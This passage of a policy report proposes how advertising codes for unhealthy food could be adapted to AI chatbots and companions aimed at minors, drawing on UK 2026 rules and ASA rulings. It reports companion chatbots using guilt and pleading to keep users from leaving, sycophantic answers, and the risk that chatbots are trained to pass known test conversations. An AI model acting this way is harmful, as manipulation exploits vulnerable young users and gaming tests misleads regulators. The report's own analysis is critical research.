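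Food codes set low age limits largely because older children can recognise an advertisement as an attempt to sell. With AI companions, the main concern is that a teenager will become attached to the product, and recognising the ad does little to prevent that. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) argues that adolescents are especially susceptible. The parts of the brain that respond to social reward develop quickly in adolescence, while the part that governs impulse control does not mature until the mid-twenties. The Common Sense survey also found that 13- and 14-year-olds trusted what chatbots told them more than older teenagers did, according to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. But direct evidence on how chatbots affect minors is limited, as JCOTS acknowledges, and none of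 it compares one age limit with another. The food evaluations don't isolate the effect of a higher age limit either, because nearly all the evaluated codes that protected teenagers were also mandatory.

Alcohol codes suggest that, at a minimum, a company should not advertise a product to people who are too young to use it. Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chat, so the cut-off for advertising that chat should be 18. For products that teenagers are allowed to use, such as ChatGPT for Teens, an advertising limit of 18 needs a separate justification.

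A single age limit of 18 treats a 17-year-old like a seven-year-old. Ireland's code avoids this by defining a child as anyone under 18 and then varying the rules by age. For example, on-screen messages must also be spoken so that children under six can understand them. A code for AI could also vary its rules by age. It could ban advertising AI companions to all minors, allow advertising study tools to teenagers, and require any ad for an AI toy that young children might see to say aloud that the toy is a machine.

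### Ads directed at children, audience shares and hours

Some codes restrict ads "directed at" children. Grammatikaki and colleagues advise regulators to consider how strongly the product, the medium and the ad itself appeal to children. Regulators can then cover ads that they would not identify from audience figures, as when the ASA ruled on a cookie ad in a Minecraft video. Appeal to children becomes harder to judge as the age limit rises, because a cartoon for six-year-olds looks different from adult entertainment, while an app that attracts 17-year-olds may look exactly like one for 20-year-olds. The makers of an AI companion with anime-style characters could plausibly argue that they designed it for adults.

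An audience-share threshold replaces the judgement with a fixed percentage of children in the audience at which advertising is restricted. Most of the codes that Grammatikaki and colleagues examined set it at 25% to 35%, and some set it at 50%.

Suppose a chocolate company runs an ad once in each of two programmes. A family talent show has 2,000,000 viewers, 10% of them children, so the ad reaches 200,000 children. A cartoon has 60,000 viewers, 70% of them children, so the ad reaches 42,000. A ban with a 35% child-audience threshold covers the cartoon but not the talent show, so it prevents 42,000 of the 242,000 child viewings, or 17%. The table compares this with other rules, assuming both programmes run at 7 pm and the company does not move its ads elsewhere.

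| Rule | Covers the cartoon? | Covers the talent show? | Child viewings prevented | Adult viewings prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 35% children | Yes | No | 42,000 | 18,000 |
| At least 20% children | Yes | No | 42,000 | 18,000 |
| At least 10% children | Yes | Yes | 242,000 | 1,818,000 |
| At least 100,000 children | No | Yes | 200,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Ban from 6 am to 10 pm | Yes | Yes | 242,000 | 1,818,000 |

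Lowering the threshold from 35% to 20% makes no difference here. A threshold of 10% covers both programmes, but children make up more than 10% of the population in many countries, so it would also cover a lot of ordinary television. A limit on the number of child viewers covers the talent show but misses the cartoon. A code could restrict any programme with an audience that is 35% children or includes 100,000 children.

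The same pattern appears in real data. Before Chile's law, the programmes covered by its first restrictions accounted for only 30% of children's exposure to unhealthy food ads, according to *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*.

A time-based ban avoids the problem of audience share but affects many more adults. Its effectiveness also depends on when young people watch. In Austria, teenagers' peak viewing runs from 2 pm to midnight, according to *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria*. A ban that ended at 10 pm would miss the last two of those hours, while a ban until midnight would leave broadcasters very little time to show the ads to adults.

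### Audience share and chatbots

An audience-share threshold would work badly for ads inside general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a chatbot has 50 million weekly users, 8% of them minors, and a children's homework app has 100,000 users, 80% of them minors. A 35% threshold would restrict ads in the homework app, which has 80,000 young users, but not in the chatbot, which has 4 million.

Even a companion platform popular with teenagers can fall below the threshold. In late 2025 Character.AI had roughly 20 million monthly users, around 10% of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. That is about 2 million minors, but the share is below every threshold in the food codes. The true share may have been higher. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* reports that the company's figure came from the ages users gave and that its chief executive expected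 new age-detection software to give a clearer picture. But reaching 35% would have required 7 million minors.

Audience share also makes less sense as a test when a platform selects ads for each user. Everyone watching a television programme sees the same commercial, but an ad below a chatbot's answer has an audience of one, so children make up either 0% or 100% of it. The same is true of most social network ads for chatbots. Restricting ads to certain hours does not help much either, since people can use these services at any time. A rule for AI advertising would work better if it depended on the age of the person about to see the ad.

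### Known and estimated age

Platforms can establish a user's age in three main ways. They can ask for a date of birth, estimate age from the user's face or behaviour, or check an identity document.

Asking users their age is the least intrusive way to establish it and the easiest to defeat. In a British study that Grammatikaki and colleagues cite, about a quarter of 8- to 11-year-olds had a social media profile, although services such as Facebook set a higher minimum age. A rule that applied only when a company knew a user's age would reward companies for not finding out. Colorado has tried to prevent this by extending its privacy duties to platforms that "willfully disregard" signs that a user is under 18. Georgetown Law's *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025) examined how this standard could apply to Roblox, TikTok and Character.AI. It identified five age-related practices,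 including asking for an age at sign-up and sending age-related data over the network. A platform that already holds such data would find it hard to argue that it did not know which users were young.

Age estimation can correct some false birth dates but makes its own errors. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), a report from a Washington technology think tank, cites the age-estimation company Yoti's "positive rate" of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds. The report does not give the age limit behind this figure, which matters because it is much easier to recognise that a 16-year-old is under 25 than that she is under 18.

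The number of errors also depends on how many adults use a service. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and its software misjudges 5% of each group:

- 500,000 minors pass as adults;
- 4.5 million adults pass as minors;
- the software labels 14 million people as minors, of whom 32% are adults.

If the company bars minors from the chatbot, those 4.5 million adults will have to prove their age. ChatGPT requests a selfie from adults it has wrongly placed in its under-18 version, and Character.AI sends people it has misjudged to an outside service that requires identification. Under a rule that covered only advertising, adults mistaken for minors would not have to prove their age. They would just not see certain ads. Regulators could therefore accept a wide margin of error. They might allow ads for companions only to users the software judges to be at least 25,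 so that mistakes would mostly hurt advertisers.

Users would still lose some privacy under such a rule. OpenAI's system draws on signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active, so it has to analyse the behaviour of both adults and children. ITIF prefers a "child flag" that parents can switch on when they set up a device, and that apps with age-restricted content would have to check for. The flag reveals little else about the child, but it protects only children whose parents use it, and it would not help a child who borrowed an adult's phone. A code could accept the flag as proof that a user is a minor without treating its absence as proof that the user is an adult.

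### How a nutrient profile model classifies a cereal

Portugal restricts advertising of a breakfast cereal to children if 100 g of it contains more than 1.5 g of saturated fat, 15 g of sugars or 1 g of salt, according to Grammatikaki and colleagues. The table applies these limits to an invented chocolate cereal before and after a recipe change.

| Per 100 g | Limit | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
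| Saturated fat | 1.5 g | 1.2 g | 1.2 g |
| Sugars | 15 g | 24 g | 14 g |
| Salt | 1 g | 0.6 g | 0.6 g |
| May the company advertise it to children? | | No | Yes |

The old recipe meets the other two limits but has too much sugar. The new one passes by 1 g, but it would fail Chile's final limit of 10 g. Models can differ even within one country. For ready meals, Austria's model allows 7.5 g of sugars per 100 g, while the WHO's European model, which researchers also use in Austria, allows 10 g.

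Setting a limit takes judgement, but applying it is mostly routine. Every packet of the cereal has nearly the same contents and the label lists them, so two inspectors should reach the same answer. A company can also work out in advance what it would have to change. Any equivalent for AI needs some of these properties, and the options below have them to different degrees.

### Classifying AI by category

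The simplest approach is to restrict advertising for AI companions and allow it for other chatbots. Most laws that do this define companions by their behavior. According to Rijo, for example, New York's 2025 law covers systems that remember users between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters.

There is some evidence that companion chatbots and general ones differ in risk. In a 2025 study that JCOTS describes, researchers posed as adolescents in crisis to test 15 companion chatbots and 10 general ones. The scenarios included suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use.

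| Result | General chatbots | Companion chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | More than 80% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for professional help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific service | 73.3% | 11.1% |

A rule limited to companion chatbots would miss much of the companionship that teenagers seek from AI. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, 79% had used an AI companion, and ChatGPT was the one they preferred. Among American teenagers, 59% had used ChatGPT and 9% Character.AI. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not a useful basis for policy. ITIF disagrees, warning that a broad definition would impose rules on voice assistants and shopping bots, where the risk of emotional dependence is negligible.

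Both arguments have some merit, but they are mainly about regulating the product. An advertising code can also consider how a company presents the product. The code could treat an ad for ChatGPT as an ad for a study tool if it offers help with chemistry homework, and apply the rules for companions if it offers someone to talk to at night. This would not stop a teenager from confiding in a chatbot advertised for homework, but it would stop companies from promoting that use to minors.

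### Classifying AI by feature

A second option is to ban advertising to minors for any chatbot with a listed feature, such as claiming to have feelings or engaging in romantic role-play. New York's 2026 law takes a similar approach to regulating the product itself.

An inspector can directly check some features, such as memory between conversations, rewards for logging in every day and a choice of romantic characters. These are the closest AI equivalent to a food's sugar content. JCOTS suggests exempting some chatbots from regulation because of their structural limits, for instance if users cannot chat for more than three hours continuously or return to an earlier conversation that the chatbot remembers.

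Other features are tendencies in what the chatbot writes, and these are harder to classify. ITIF cites research by Anthropic that found 9% of its chatbot's answers sycophantic, meaning that they flattered or agreed with the user too readily. Anyone drafting a code would have to decide what counts as flattery and whether 9% is acceptable. ITIF notes that one user may see politeness where another sees sycophancy. "I'm happy to help" is literally a claim to have a feeling, but few people would want to restrict advertising for an AI maths tutor because it writes this.

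The same feature can help one child and harm another. Follow-up questions may lead a pupil to learn more about photosynthesis, or keep a lonely teenager talking until two in the morning. Sugar poses a similar problem because a little does no harm. A nutrient model can deal with that by setting a limit, but nobody has yet established a safe amount of simulated affection.

### Classifying AI by tested behaviour

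The third option is to test what a chatbot does and allow advertising only if it meets a standard. Testers could pose as 14-year-olds in several hundred conversations and record how often the chatbot claims to love them, discourages them from leaving or mishandles a mention of self-harm. This measures the behaviour that worries people and applies equally to companions and general assistants.

The main difficulty is that chatbots do not give the same answer every time. If a chatbot makes no romantic advances in 100 test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no failures, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 conversations without a failure. Even at 1%, a service that held a million conversations a day with minors would produce 10,000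 failures daily.

Short tests may also miss problems that develop over time. JCOTS cites evidence that safeguards can fail in long conversations. It also cites a six-month study in which participants who started with practical tasks often drifted into more intimate exchanges. Another study examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after extended chatbot use. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of cases. These 19 people are not typical users, so the figure can't be compared with the results for simulated crises, but it does suggest that tests should include some long conversations, preferably spread over several weeks.

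A code would probably need all three methods. It could use the category to decide which products need the closest scrutiny, inspect fixed features, and test only behaviour that varies.

### Updates, users and expired results

A cereal's score remains valid until the manufacturer changes the recipe, but a developer may change a chatbot many times a year. JCOTS warns that findings about a chatbot in 2022 may not hold for the same chatbot in 2024. Its name can stay the same, so an ad approved in March may be promoting a product that behaves quite differently by September.

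Users change the product as well. A chatbot with a memory adapts to each person, and some platforms let users create their own characters. Rijo reports that Character.AI had more than 18 million of these by May 2026. Testing every character is impossible, and the average result would be a poor guide to the worst ones. A regulator could test the most popular characters and a random sample of the rest, or assess whether the platform's controls work whatever character a user chooses.

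Companies may also give minors a separate version, as OpenAI does. It would be fair to judge ads aimed at teenagers by the teenage version, provided that teenagers receive it. Testers would need to try the service with a minor's account, an account that gave a false adult age and, where the company permits it, no account.

A test result should apply to one version of a chatbot and lapse after a set period or a major update. Minor updates are too frequent for a full test each time, so a regulator might accept a short repeat test and order a full one if the results changed. The company would lose permission to advertise until the new version passed, but minors who already used the chatbot could keep using it.

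### When companies write the criteria

Companies know their products best, and ITIF wants them to develop shared safety standards. It cites existing measures such as OpenAI's age prediction and Meta's requirement that a parent approve a teenager's access to AI characters. Food companies also knew their products best when they wrote their own nutrition criteria, yet most products that met those criteria failed the WHO's.

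Bernstein explains why chatbot companies might also set a low standard. A company that makes its chatbot less engaging is likely to lose users to competitors that do not. If rivals have to agree on a standard, the easiest one to accept is one that all their existing products meet.

App-store age ratings can be unreliable when developers classify their own products. Rijo reports that Deepsee.io, which checks the quality of advertising space, examined 4,346 companion apps and found that 60% had ratings that made them accessible to minors. On Apple's store, 1,058 were rated suitable from age four. Of the 306 apps on both Apple's and Google's stores, 106 were open to minors on Google's but rated 17+ on Apple's. Deepsee.io has a commercial interest in finding problems, and some of these apps may be harmless, but the conflicting ratings for those 106 apps cannot both be right.

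A company that designs its own test knows the test conversations in advance, so it can train its chatbot to handle those well without improving much elsewhere. An independent body should therefore set the criteria and keep some of the conversations secret. Companies could still propose criteria and provide data on how minors use their products.

### The objection from AI's benefits

ITIF objects to comparisons between chatbots and cigarettes. It argues that all tobacco harms children, whatever the brand, while chatbots differ widely, and that the evidence linking cigarettes to disease is far stronger than any evidence of harm from chatbots. It adds that chatbots can help children. Its earlier article, *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), argues that AI tutors can adapt to a pupil's pace and style of learning and offer help without judgement. Teenagers also use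 AI companions to seek advice and practise social skills.

The evidence for these benefits is no stronger than the evidence for the harms. Nearly 40% of the companion users in the Common Sense survey said they had used social skills practised with AI in real life, but nobody verified this. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms of depression and anxiety improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three. Bernstein cites early research suggesting that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the real conversations they need.

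ITIF is right that chatbots are unlike cigarettes, which is a good reason not to copy tobacco's near-total advertising bans without further argument. But foods also differ widely, which is why food codes use nutrient profile models. Variation between products supports a rule that distinguishes better ones from worse. ITIF accepts this in one area, since it praises a Utah law that requires testing to show that a mental health chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist.

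The loss of benefits is also a stronger objection to banning a product than to restricting its advertising. If a company could not advertise a maths tutor to 14-year-olds, it could still advertise to parents and schools, and pupils could still use the tutor. Some pupils would never hear of it, most likely those whose parents and schools were least informed. ITIF also argues that advertising pays for free services, but that argument concerns ads shown inside chatbots, not ads that recruit new users.

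### A complete ban or a standard

Bernstein proposes to treat AI companions more like drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its chatbot stays within its guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its makers intend it for a medical purpose. Bernstein would look at a product's effect on health instead. For companions already on the market, the main tool would be recall. Bernstein argues that laws barring minors from companions are in effect recalls, because companies could bring the products back once they had proved them safe.

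The proposal requires more evidence than anyone can yet provide. It could take years to show that a chatbot does not displace friendships, and by then the company would have replaced the version researchers studied. Bernstein also treats the harm to public health as demonstrated, while JCOTS finds little evidence of cause and effect across the population.

The same burden of proof would be easier to justify for advertising, because a company could keep offering its chatbot but would have to meet a standard before promoting it to minors. This differs from a ban on all AI advertising to minors, although people may call both a "ban".

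| | Ban on all AI advertising to minors | Ban except for products that meet a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor that passes the tests | No advertising | Advertising allowed |
| Companion that nobody has tested | No advertising | No advertising |
| Chatbot after a major update | No advertising | New test needed |
| Reward for making the product safer | None | Permission to advertise |
| Main difficulty | Deciding what counts as an AI product | Designing the tests and paying for them |

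A complete ban needs no tests, and product updates do not affect it. Quebec's ban covers almost every product, but a ban on advertising AI products would have to distinguish them from other products, and search engines, phones and photo apps now contain AI too. For AI toys aimed at young children, the boundary is fairly clear and a complete ban would be workable.

For teenagers, a standard is the better choice if no product may advertise until it has passed. Judging by the crisis tests, it would probably be hard for companions to qualify at first, while many study tools might qualify quickly. The standard would also have to cover shared names, since an ad for ChatGPT for Teens also promotes the adult product's name. A code could allow such ads only if teenagers who respond to them get the approved version, even after entering a false age.

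## Which media and selling techniques a code covers

Britain's newest food advertising rules let companies move their advertising to other media, or promote a brand without showing the product. Since 5 January 2026, companies may not advertise identifiable unhealthy food on television from 5:30am to 9pm, or in paid online media at any time. Unlike the British rules of 2007–09, these restrictions apply whatever share of the audience is children.

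### What the British rules of 2026 cover

The law restricts only "less healthy" products, which are those that fail the government's nutrient profile model and belong to one of 13 categories, such as confectionery, crisps, breakfast cereals and pizza. Chocolate spread belongs to none of the 13, so companies may still advertise it. *Mind the gaps*, a report by Bone, Beloe and colleagues for the British research foundation Nesta, estimates that about 60% of supermarket spending on food that fails the model goes on products outside these categories.

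An ad must also be for an "identifiable" product, meaning one that an average consumer would recognise as the product being advertised. According to CAP and BCAP's *Implementation of the “less healthy” food and drink product advertising restrictions*, the ASA judges this by what viewers are likely to think, not by what the advertiser intended. A biscuit shown briefly in the background does not count as identifiable.

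Online, the law applies only to paid advertising. Suppose a chocolate company gives a YouTuber money or free chocolate in return for eating its new bar in a video. The law covers the video if she posts it on her own channel, but not if the company posts it on its channel, because nobody has paid for the placement. If the company then pays YouTube to promote its post, the law covers that post.

These are the main exemptions:

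- brand advertising that does not depict a specific less healthy product;
- food companies with fewer than 250 employees, counting franchisees and staff abroad;
- posters, print and cinema;
- radio, and online audio such as podcasts;
- companies' own websites, apps, emails and social media accounts.

Britain's older, weaker advertising code still applies to unhealthy food ads that fall outside the new law. It bars posters for these foods within 100 metres of a school, or where under-16s make up more than 25% of the audience. The government left posters out of the new law because it found that children spend most of their media time on television and the internet, and it did not expect a poster ban to reduce childhood obesity enough to justify the cost.

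The government's 2020 proposal covered companies' own channels, but ministers dropped these from the plan in 2021 after industry objected. These channels reach a lot of people. Bone and colleagues asked more than 1,500 adults to record the emails, texts and app notifications they received from food companies. On a typical day 73% received at least one, and 64% of the messages promoted an unhealthy product or came from a brand associated with unhealthy food. The study did not include children.

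### How the brand exemption came about

The government first proposed the restrictions in 2018, and Parliament passed them in April 2022. Ministers planned to bring them into force by the end of that year but postponed them to January 2024 and then to October 2025.

In early 2025 the ASA published draft guidance suggesting that the law could cover some ads that showed no product, if people strongly associated the brand with less healthy food. Public health groups read the law the same way. *Protecting children or protecting profits?*, an article by the campaign group Food Active, describes a strong reaction from industry. Ministers sided with the companies, saying that they had never meant the law to cover brand advertising and that Parliament had understood this when it passed the law.

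In May 2025 the government announced that it would write the exemption into regulations. It delayed the law again, to January 2026, to allow time to consult on them. In return, advertisers and broadcasters agreed to follow the restrictions voluntarily from October 2025. The government consulted on whether the wording was clear, not on whether brands should be exempt.

A brand normally loses the exemption if its name is also the full name of a less healthy product. The draft made an exception for long-standing company names. After the consultation, the UK government extended this exception to product ranges, provided that the brand was already using the name before 16 July 2025, according to its *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions for less healthy food* (2025). A brand that began as a single chocolate bar and grew into a range can therefore keep advertising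 under the bar's name, as long as the ad does not otherwise depict the bar. The cut-off date prevents companies from inventing new ranges to exploit the exception.

The government argues that the exemption gives brands a reason to develop and promote healthier products. Policy experts interviewed for *A ‘major breakthrough’, yet potentially ‘entirely ineffective’?* before the law passed warned that companies would switch to forms of brand marketing they already used. The harm from such a switch depends on how much brand advertising affects what children eat. Food Active cites a study in which ads showing only a brand increased children's energy intake about as much as product ads did. Bone and colleagues consider some effect likely but describe the evidence as limited and mixed.

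### The regulator's first rulings

The ASA published its first four rulings on 15 April 2026, and the law firm Lewis Silkin summarises six more from later in the year. The ASA found four breaches across these ten cases.

One breach was an Instagram ad for M&M's that appeared four days after the law took effect. It showed two cartoon sweets with faces, arms and legs, one round and green and the other oval and yellow, and the words "For a truly unique event". The campaign group Bite Back complained. Mars replied that the ad showed no packaging or food, and that the characters were mascots for the whole brand.

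The ASA agreed with Mars that the M&M's name and logo qualified for the brand exemption because they cover a whole range, even though consumers would recognise an ad for M&M's and every M&M's product is less healthy. The green character also qualified, because several varieties of M&M's are round. But the ASA decided that the yellow character depicted a specific product and so did not qualify, because only Peanut M&M's are oval and they come in yellow packets. On this reasoning, Mars could probably have kept the ad legal by using two round characters, although a child would have noticed little difference.

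The ASA rejected a complaint about an Instagram post in which John Fisher, an influencer known as Big John, visited a new branch of German Doner Kebab. The ASA describes him ordering a chicken kebab and a rice bowl at the counter. The post promotes food much more directly than the M&M's ad, but according to CAP, none of the four food items shown failed the nutrient profile model, and a can of Diet Coke appeared too briefly to matter. The company had given Fisher a list of items he could show, according to *Less healthy, more scrutiny* (2026), a review of the rulings by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

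Both decisions follow from a law that restricts products, not brands or types of restaurant. In *From principle to practice* (2026), ASA chief executive Guy Parker says that many complainants wrongly assume a product is less healthy. One of the law's aims is to encourage manufacturers to change their recipes, and some have done so to pass the test.

The ASA has also had to decide what an ad is promoting. A television commercial for the travel company On the Beach showed a boy taking a chocolate doughnut in an airport lounge. The ASA rejected the complaint because it thought viewers would see the doughnut as an example of what the lounge offered. But it found a breach in a paid post for Lidl in which an influencer ate two bakery products, because one was a less healthy pastry, even though the other was a cheese pretzel that companies may advertise.

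### Where the advertising went

The earliest market data come from *LHF advertising after the watershed* by Ebiquity, a media consultancy that sells advice to advertisers. The figures cover October to December 2025, when companies were following the rules voluntarily. The volume of television advertising was 7% lower than a year earlier, but it fell by 61% for confectionery and snacks and by 72% for frozen food. Five of the twelve confectionery and snack brands that had advertised most heavily in late 2024 did not advertise on traditional television in those months.

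Other companies stayed on television and changed their ads. Soft drink brands advertised sugar-free versions of their drinks during the day and full-sugar ones after 9pm. One chocolate company removed the chocolate from its daytime ad and relied on viewers to recognise the branding. Ebiquity describes the fall in confectionery advertising as a deliberate move away from television, but its figures do not show where the money went.

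Later figures suggest that companies have obeyed the rules by changing what their ads show. Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reports an analysis by the advertising technology firm XR of British Christmas ads for all kinds of products. The share showing an identifiable less healthy food fell from 23% in 2024 (roughly 17 of 73 ads) to 2% in 2026 (one of 54). Over the same period, the share with celebrities rose from 30% to 56%. Most of those celebrity appearances may be unrelated to the food rules, since the sample includes campaigns such as one for sportswear.

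System1, a company that tests ads on viewers, found that the short-term sales it predicts from ads in the affected food sectors had fallen by 8.3% since 2025, while its score for long-term brand-building had hardly changed (Advanced Television, *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential*, 2026). These are forecasts, not sales figures, but they fit a shift from product ads to brand ads.

Bone and colleagues estimate that the law covers about 8% of 2024 spending on food and drink ads, and that only about 1% will be affected once companies have moved money to exempt media and brand advertising. The 1% figure is a projection that relies partly on a 2021 government assumption that companies would redirect 81% of the lost spending to other media, most of all posters. The spending total also includes alcohol, and it counts each pound equally, whether it pays for a late-night television ad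 for adults or an ad that children see. Children's exposure to unhealthy food ads could therefore fall by much more than 1%.

Food companies' spending on outdoor advertising was already rising before the law. Bone and colleagues report that it rose by 59% in real terms between 2018 and 2024, and Food Foundation's *'World leading' junk food advertising ban still allowing businesses to target children* gives a rise of 28% from 2021 to 2024. A further increase in 2026 would not by itself show that the law had moved ads outdoors. Campaigners also say that large fast-food chains are using social media to reach young people, according to Retail Gazette's *Junk food chains getting around advert rules by using social media* (2026).

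Children also still see ads for food that many people would call unhealthy. In *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026), the Obesity Health Alliance, a coalition of health groups, checked the ads shown before 9pm during the final of *Britain's Got Talent*. Seven identifiable products, including burgers and crisps, were in the restricted categories but passed the nutrient test, which dates from 2004–05. The coalition estimated that six would fail an updated test, which the government published in January 2026 but had not applied to advertising by October.

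The main academic evaluation, *A multicomponent evaluation of new restrictions on marketing of less healthy foods* (2025), has not yet reported results. Jean Adams, who led the 2012 study of the earlier British rules, is leading it at the University of Cambridge. The researchers will track television and online ads and the purchases of about 30,000 households. Their data begin in September 2024, early enough to capture voluntary changes by companies that a study treating late 2025 as the "before" period would miss. They plan to measure adults' exposure to television ads. For young people aged 10 to 17, they will compare what British respondents remember seeing with answers from other countries, so direct evidence on children's exposure may remain limited.

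### The same exemptions applied to AI

The table shows how the British rules would treat different promotions if a country copied them but restricted AI companions instead of unhealthy food.

| Promotion of an AI companion | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid Instagram ad that shows the chatbot | Yes | It is a paid online ad for an identifiable product |
| Video by an influencer who got a free subscription in return | Yes | A gift can count as payment |
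| Video on the company's own TikTok account | No | Nobody paid for the placement |
| Poster in a metro station | No | The rules leave out posters |
| Podcast ad | No | The rules leave out online audio |
| Phone ad in which a teenager briefly talks to the companion | Probably not | Viewers would see an ad for the phone |
| Three free months of the paid version | No | A price offer is not itself a paid ad |
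| Button in a messaging app with the same owner | No | The company is using its own app |
| Message from the chatbot asking the user to stay | No | Nobody paid to place it |

A code could easily close some of these gaps by adding posters and audio to its list of media. In autumn 2025 the maker of Friend, a pendant containing an AI companion, covered much of New York's subway with posters in a campaign that reportedly cost more than $1 million. Schoolchildren who use the subway would have seen the posters, and a ban on online ads would not have applied to them.

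The exemption for small companies would be a bigger problem. It makes sense for food because a restaurant chain needs more staff to serve more customers. Mishcon de Reya reports that the bubble tea chain Bubbleology qualified with 227 employees. The ASA found a single branch of the fried chicken chain Morley's in breach because the chain as a whole employed at least 250 people. But software companies can reach millions of users with very few staff. Character.AI had about 70 employees in 2025, so it would have been exempt. An exemption for AI companies should depend on the number of users or, better still, the number of users who are minors.

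### When the brand is the product

A brand exemption could cover most advertising for ChatGPT. OpenAI uses that name for the chatbot, the app and a range that includes free, paid and teenage versions. If a code copied the British rules, an ad showing only the name and logo would count as promoting a range, and the exception for established names would protect it as long as the name, which dates from 2022, was older than the cut-off date.

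With chatbots, a brand ad is also closer to a product ad than it is with food. A child who sees the ChatGPT logo only has to type the name to start using the product, while one who sees the Cadbury logo still has to go to a shop and choose something. A brand exemption would do less damage where the company and its chatbot have different names, as with Google and Gemini, since a general ad for Google may have nothing to do with AI.

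The M&M's ruling would make the exemption narrower for companions built around a character. If an oval yellow cartoon character can depict a bag of peanut sweets, an ad showing Ani, the animated companion in the Grok app, clearly depicts a specific product. A company could then advertise a general chatbot by name but could not show a companion's face in an ad, even though many teenagers use general chatbots for companionship.

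Bone and colleagues describe two alternatives for food. Abu Dhabi allows some brand advertising only if the ad features a healthier product. Earlier British guidance restricted brand ads if the brand was synonymous with an unhealthy product. The first approach would suit AI better, because it avoids arguments about what a name brings to mind. In ads that minors see, a company could use a shared name only if the ad features a version approved for minors. Purely corporate ads could remain exempt unless the company shares its name with a restricted chatbot.

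### Free plans and built-in chatbots

A free student plan may build a habit even more effectively than free cigarettes did. A cigarette is gone in minutes, but after a term of use a chatbot has stored conversations and preferences that the student may lose by switching to a rival. When the free period ends, paying is the easiest way to continue as before.

A ban on free samples would suit chatbots poorly, because most have a free version that never expires. Banning that version would amount to requiring minors to pay, which would hurt poorer pupils most. A better rule would forbid companies to offer minors a paid plan that is free for a few months and then starts charging, while allowing free access with no end date. The code would have to cover such offers explicitly, because advertising rules do not normally cover prices. England, for example, has a separate ban on offers such as "3 for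 2" on unhealthy packaged food, which took effect in October 2025.

Default placement of an AI product in an app or on a phone is harder to classify. Meta pays nobody to put its assistant in WhatsApp, which it owns, so the British approach would not cover the assistant's button. The answer might be different if one company paid another. British guidance says that a product listing in a supermarket's app can count as a paid ad if the manufacturer's deal with the supermarket gives it extra prominence. A Google executive testified in 2025 that Google was paying Samsung to install Gemini on Samsung phones. Under similar reasoning, a regulator might treat a prominent Gemini button on those phones as paid advertising, but not the same button on Google's own phones.

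A child sees no difference between the two buttons. A payment test works tolerably well for food, because food companies usually have to pay to reach large numbers of children, but it works badly for a company that already owns an app children use every day. For built-in chatbots, a code's test should therefore be whether the company switched the feature on for a minor who had not requested it, whoever owns the app.

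### When the chatbot does the persuading

Unlike a chocolate bar, a chatbot can urge a user to stay, come back or pay for an upgrade. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper by Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp, examined what happens when users try to leave. For the study, a language model chatted with companions on six popular apps and then said goodbye, 200 times on each.

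On five of the apps, the companions responded to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes with some form of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or described grabbing the user's arm to stop them from leaving. The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, did none of this, so such replies are avoidable in companion chatbots.

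The researchers tested these replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times compared with neutral ones. The increase starts from a low base. If people normally sent one message for every five goodbyes, 14 times as many would still be fewer than three messages per goodbye. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app. The experiments did not include minors, who might respond more strongly or find the messages silly.

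Messages that beg users not to leave a companion app can reasonably be called marketing. These apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and sometimes ads, all of which depend on people continuing to use them. A shop assistant who begs a customer not to leave is selling, even without naming a product. A definition of advertising as broad as the tobacco convention's could plausibly include such messages.

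On the other hand, almost all companies want people to keep using their products. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers and game designers add new levels, and people don't usually call these advertisements. An AI companion that says "Don't go" may also be playing a part the user asked for. It's possible that no employee wrote the line, since a model can learn to produce such replies from training that rewards long conversations. If every such reply counted as an ad, an advertising regulator would have to supervise millions of private conversations.

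The usual remedies for advertising would not help much with chatbots that plead with users to stay. Regulators often require companies to label ads so that people can recognise them, but an "advertisement" label beside "Please don't leave me" would do little for a lonely 13-year-old. A rule on product design can forbid the pleading, and testers can check compliance by saying goodbye to the chatbot a few hundred times, as the Harvard researchers did.

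A marketing code could ban AI companions from asking minors for money without having to judge the rest of the conversation. In January 2025 advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that companions on Replika, an app for adults, sent users blurred romantic images that they had to pay to see. A companion that did this to a minor would be promoting a particular purchase at a particular price. A code could also ban notifications that say "I miss you" after the user has closed the app, since they serve the same purpose as a shop's email to a lapsed customer. California's SB 1119 deals with notifications, pleas to return and requests for purchases in a single law on the product, so a legislature can restrict them without first deciding which are marketing.

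## Monitoring, complaints and penalties

California's SB 1119, like any rule on marketing, will protect minors only if somebody can tell when a company breaks it. Researchers know how to check food advertising on television, where everyone watching a channel sees the same commercials, but their methods work badly for ads that a platform picks for each user.

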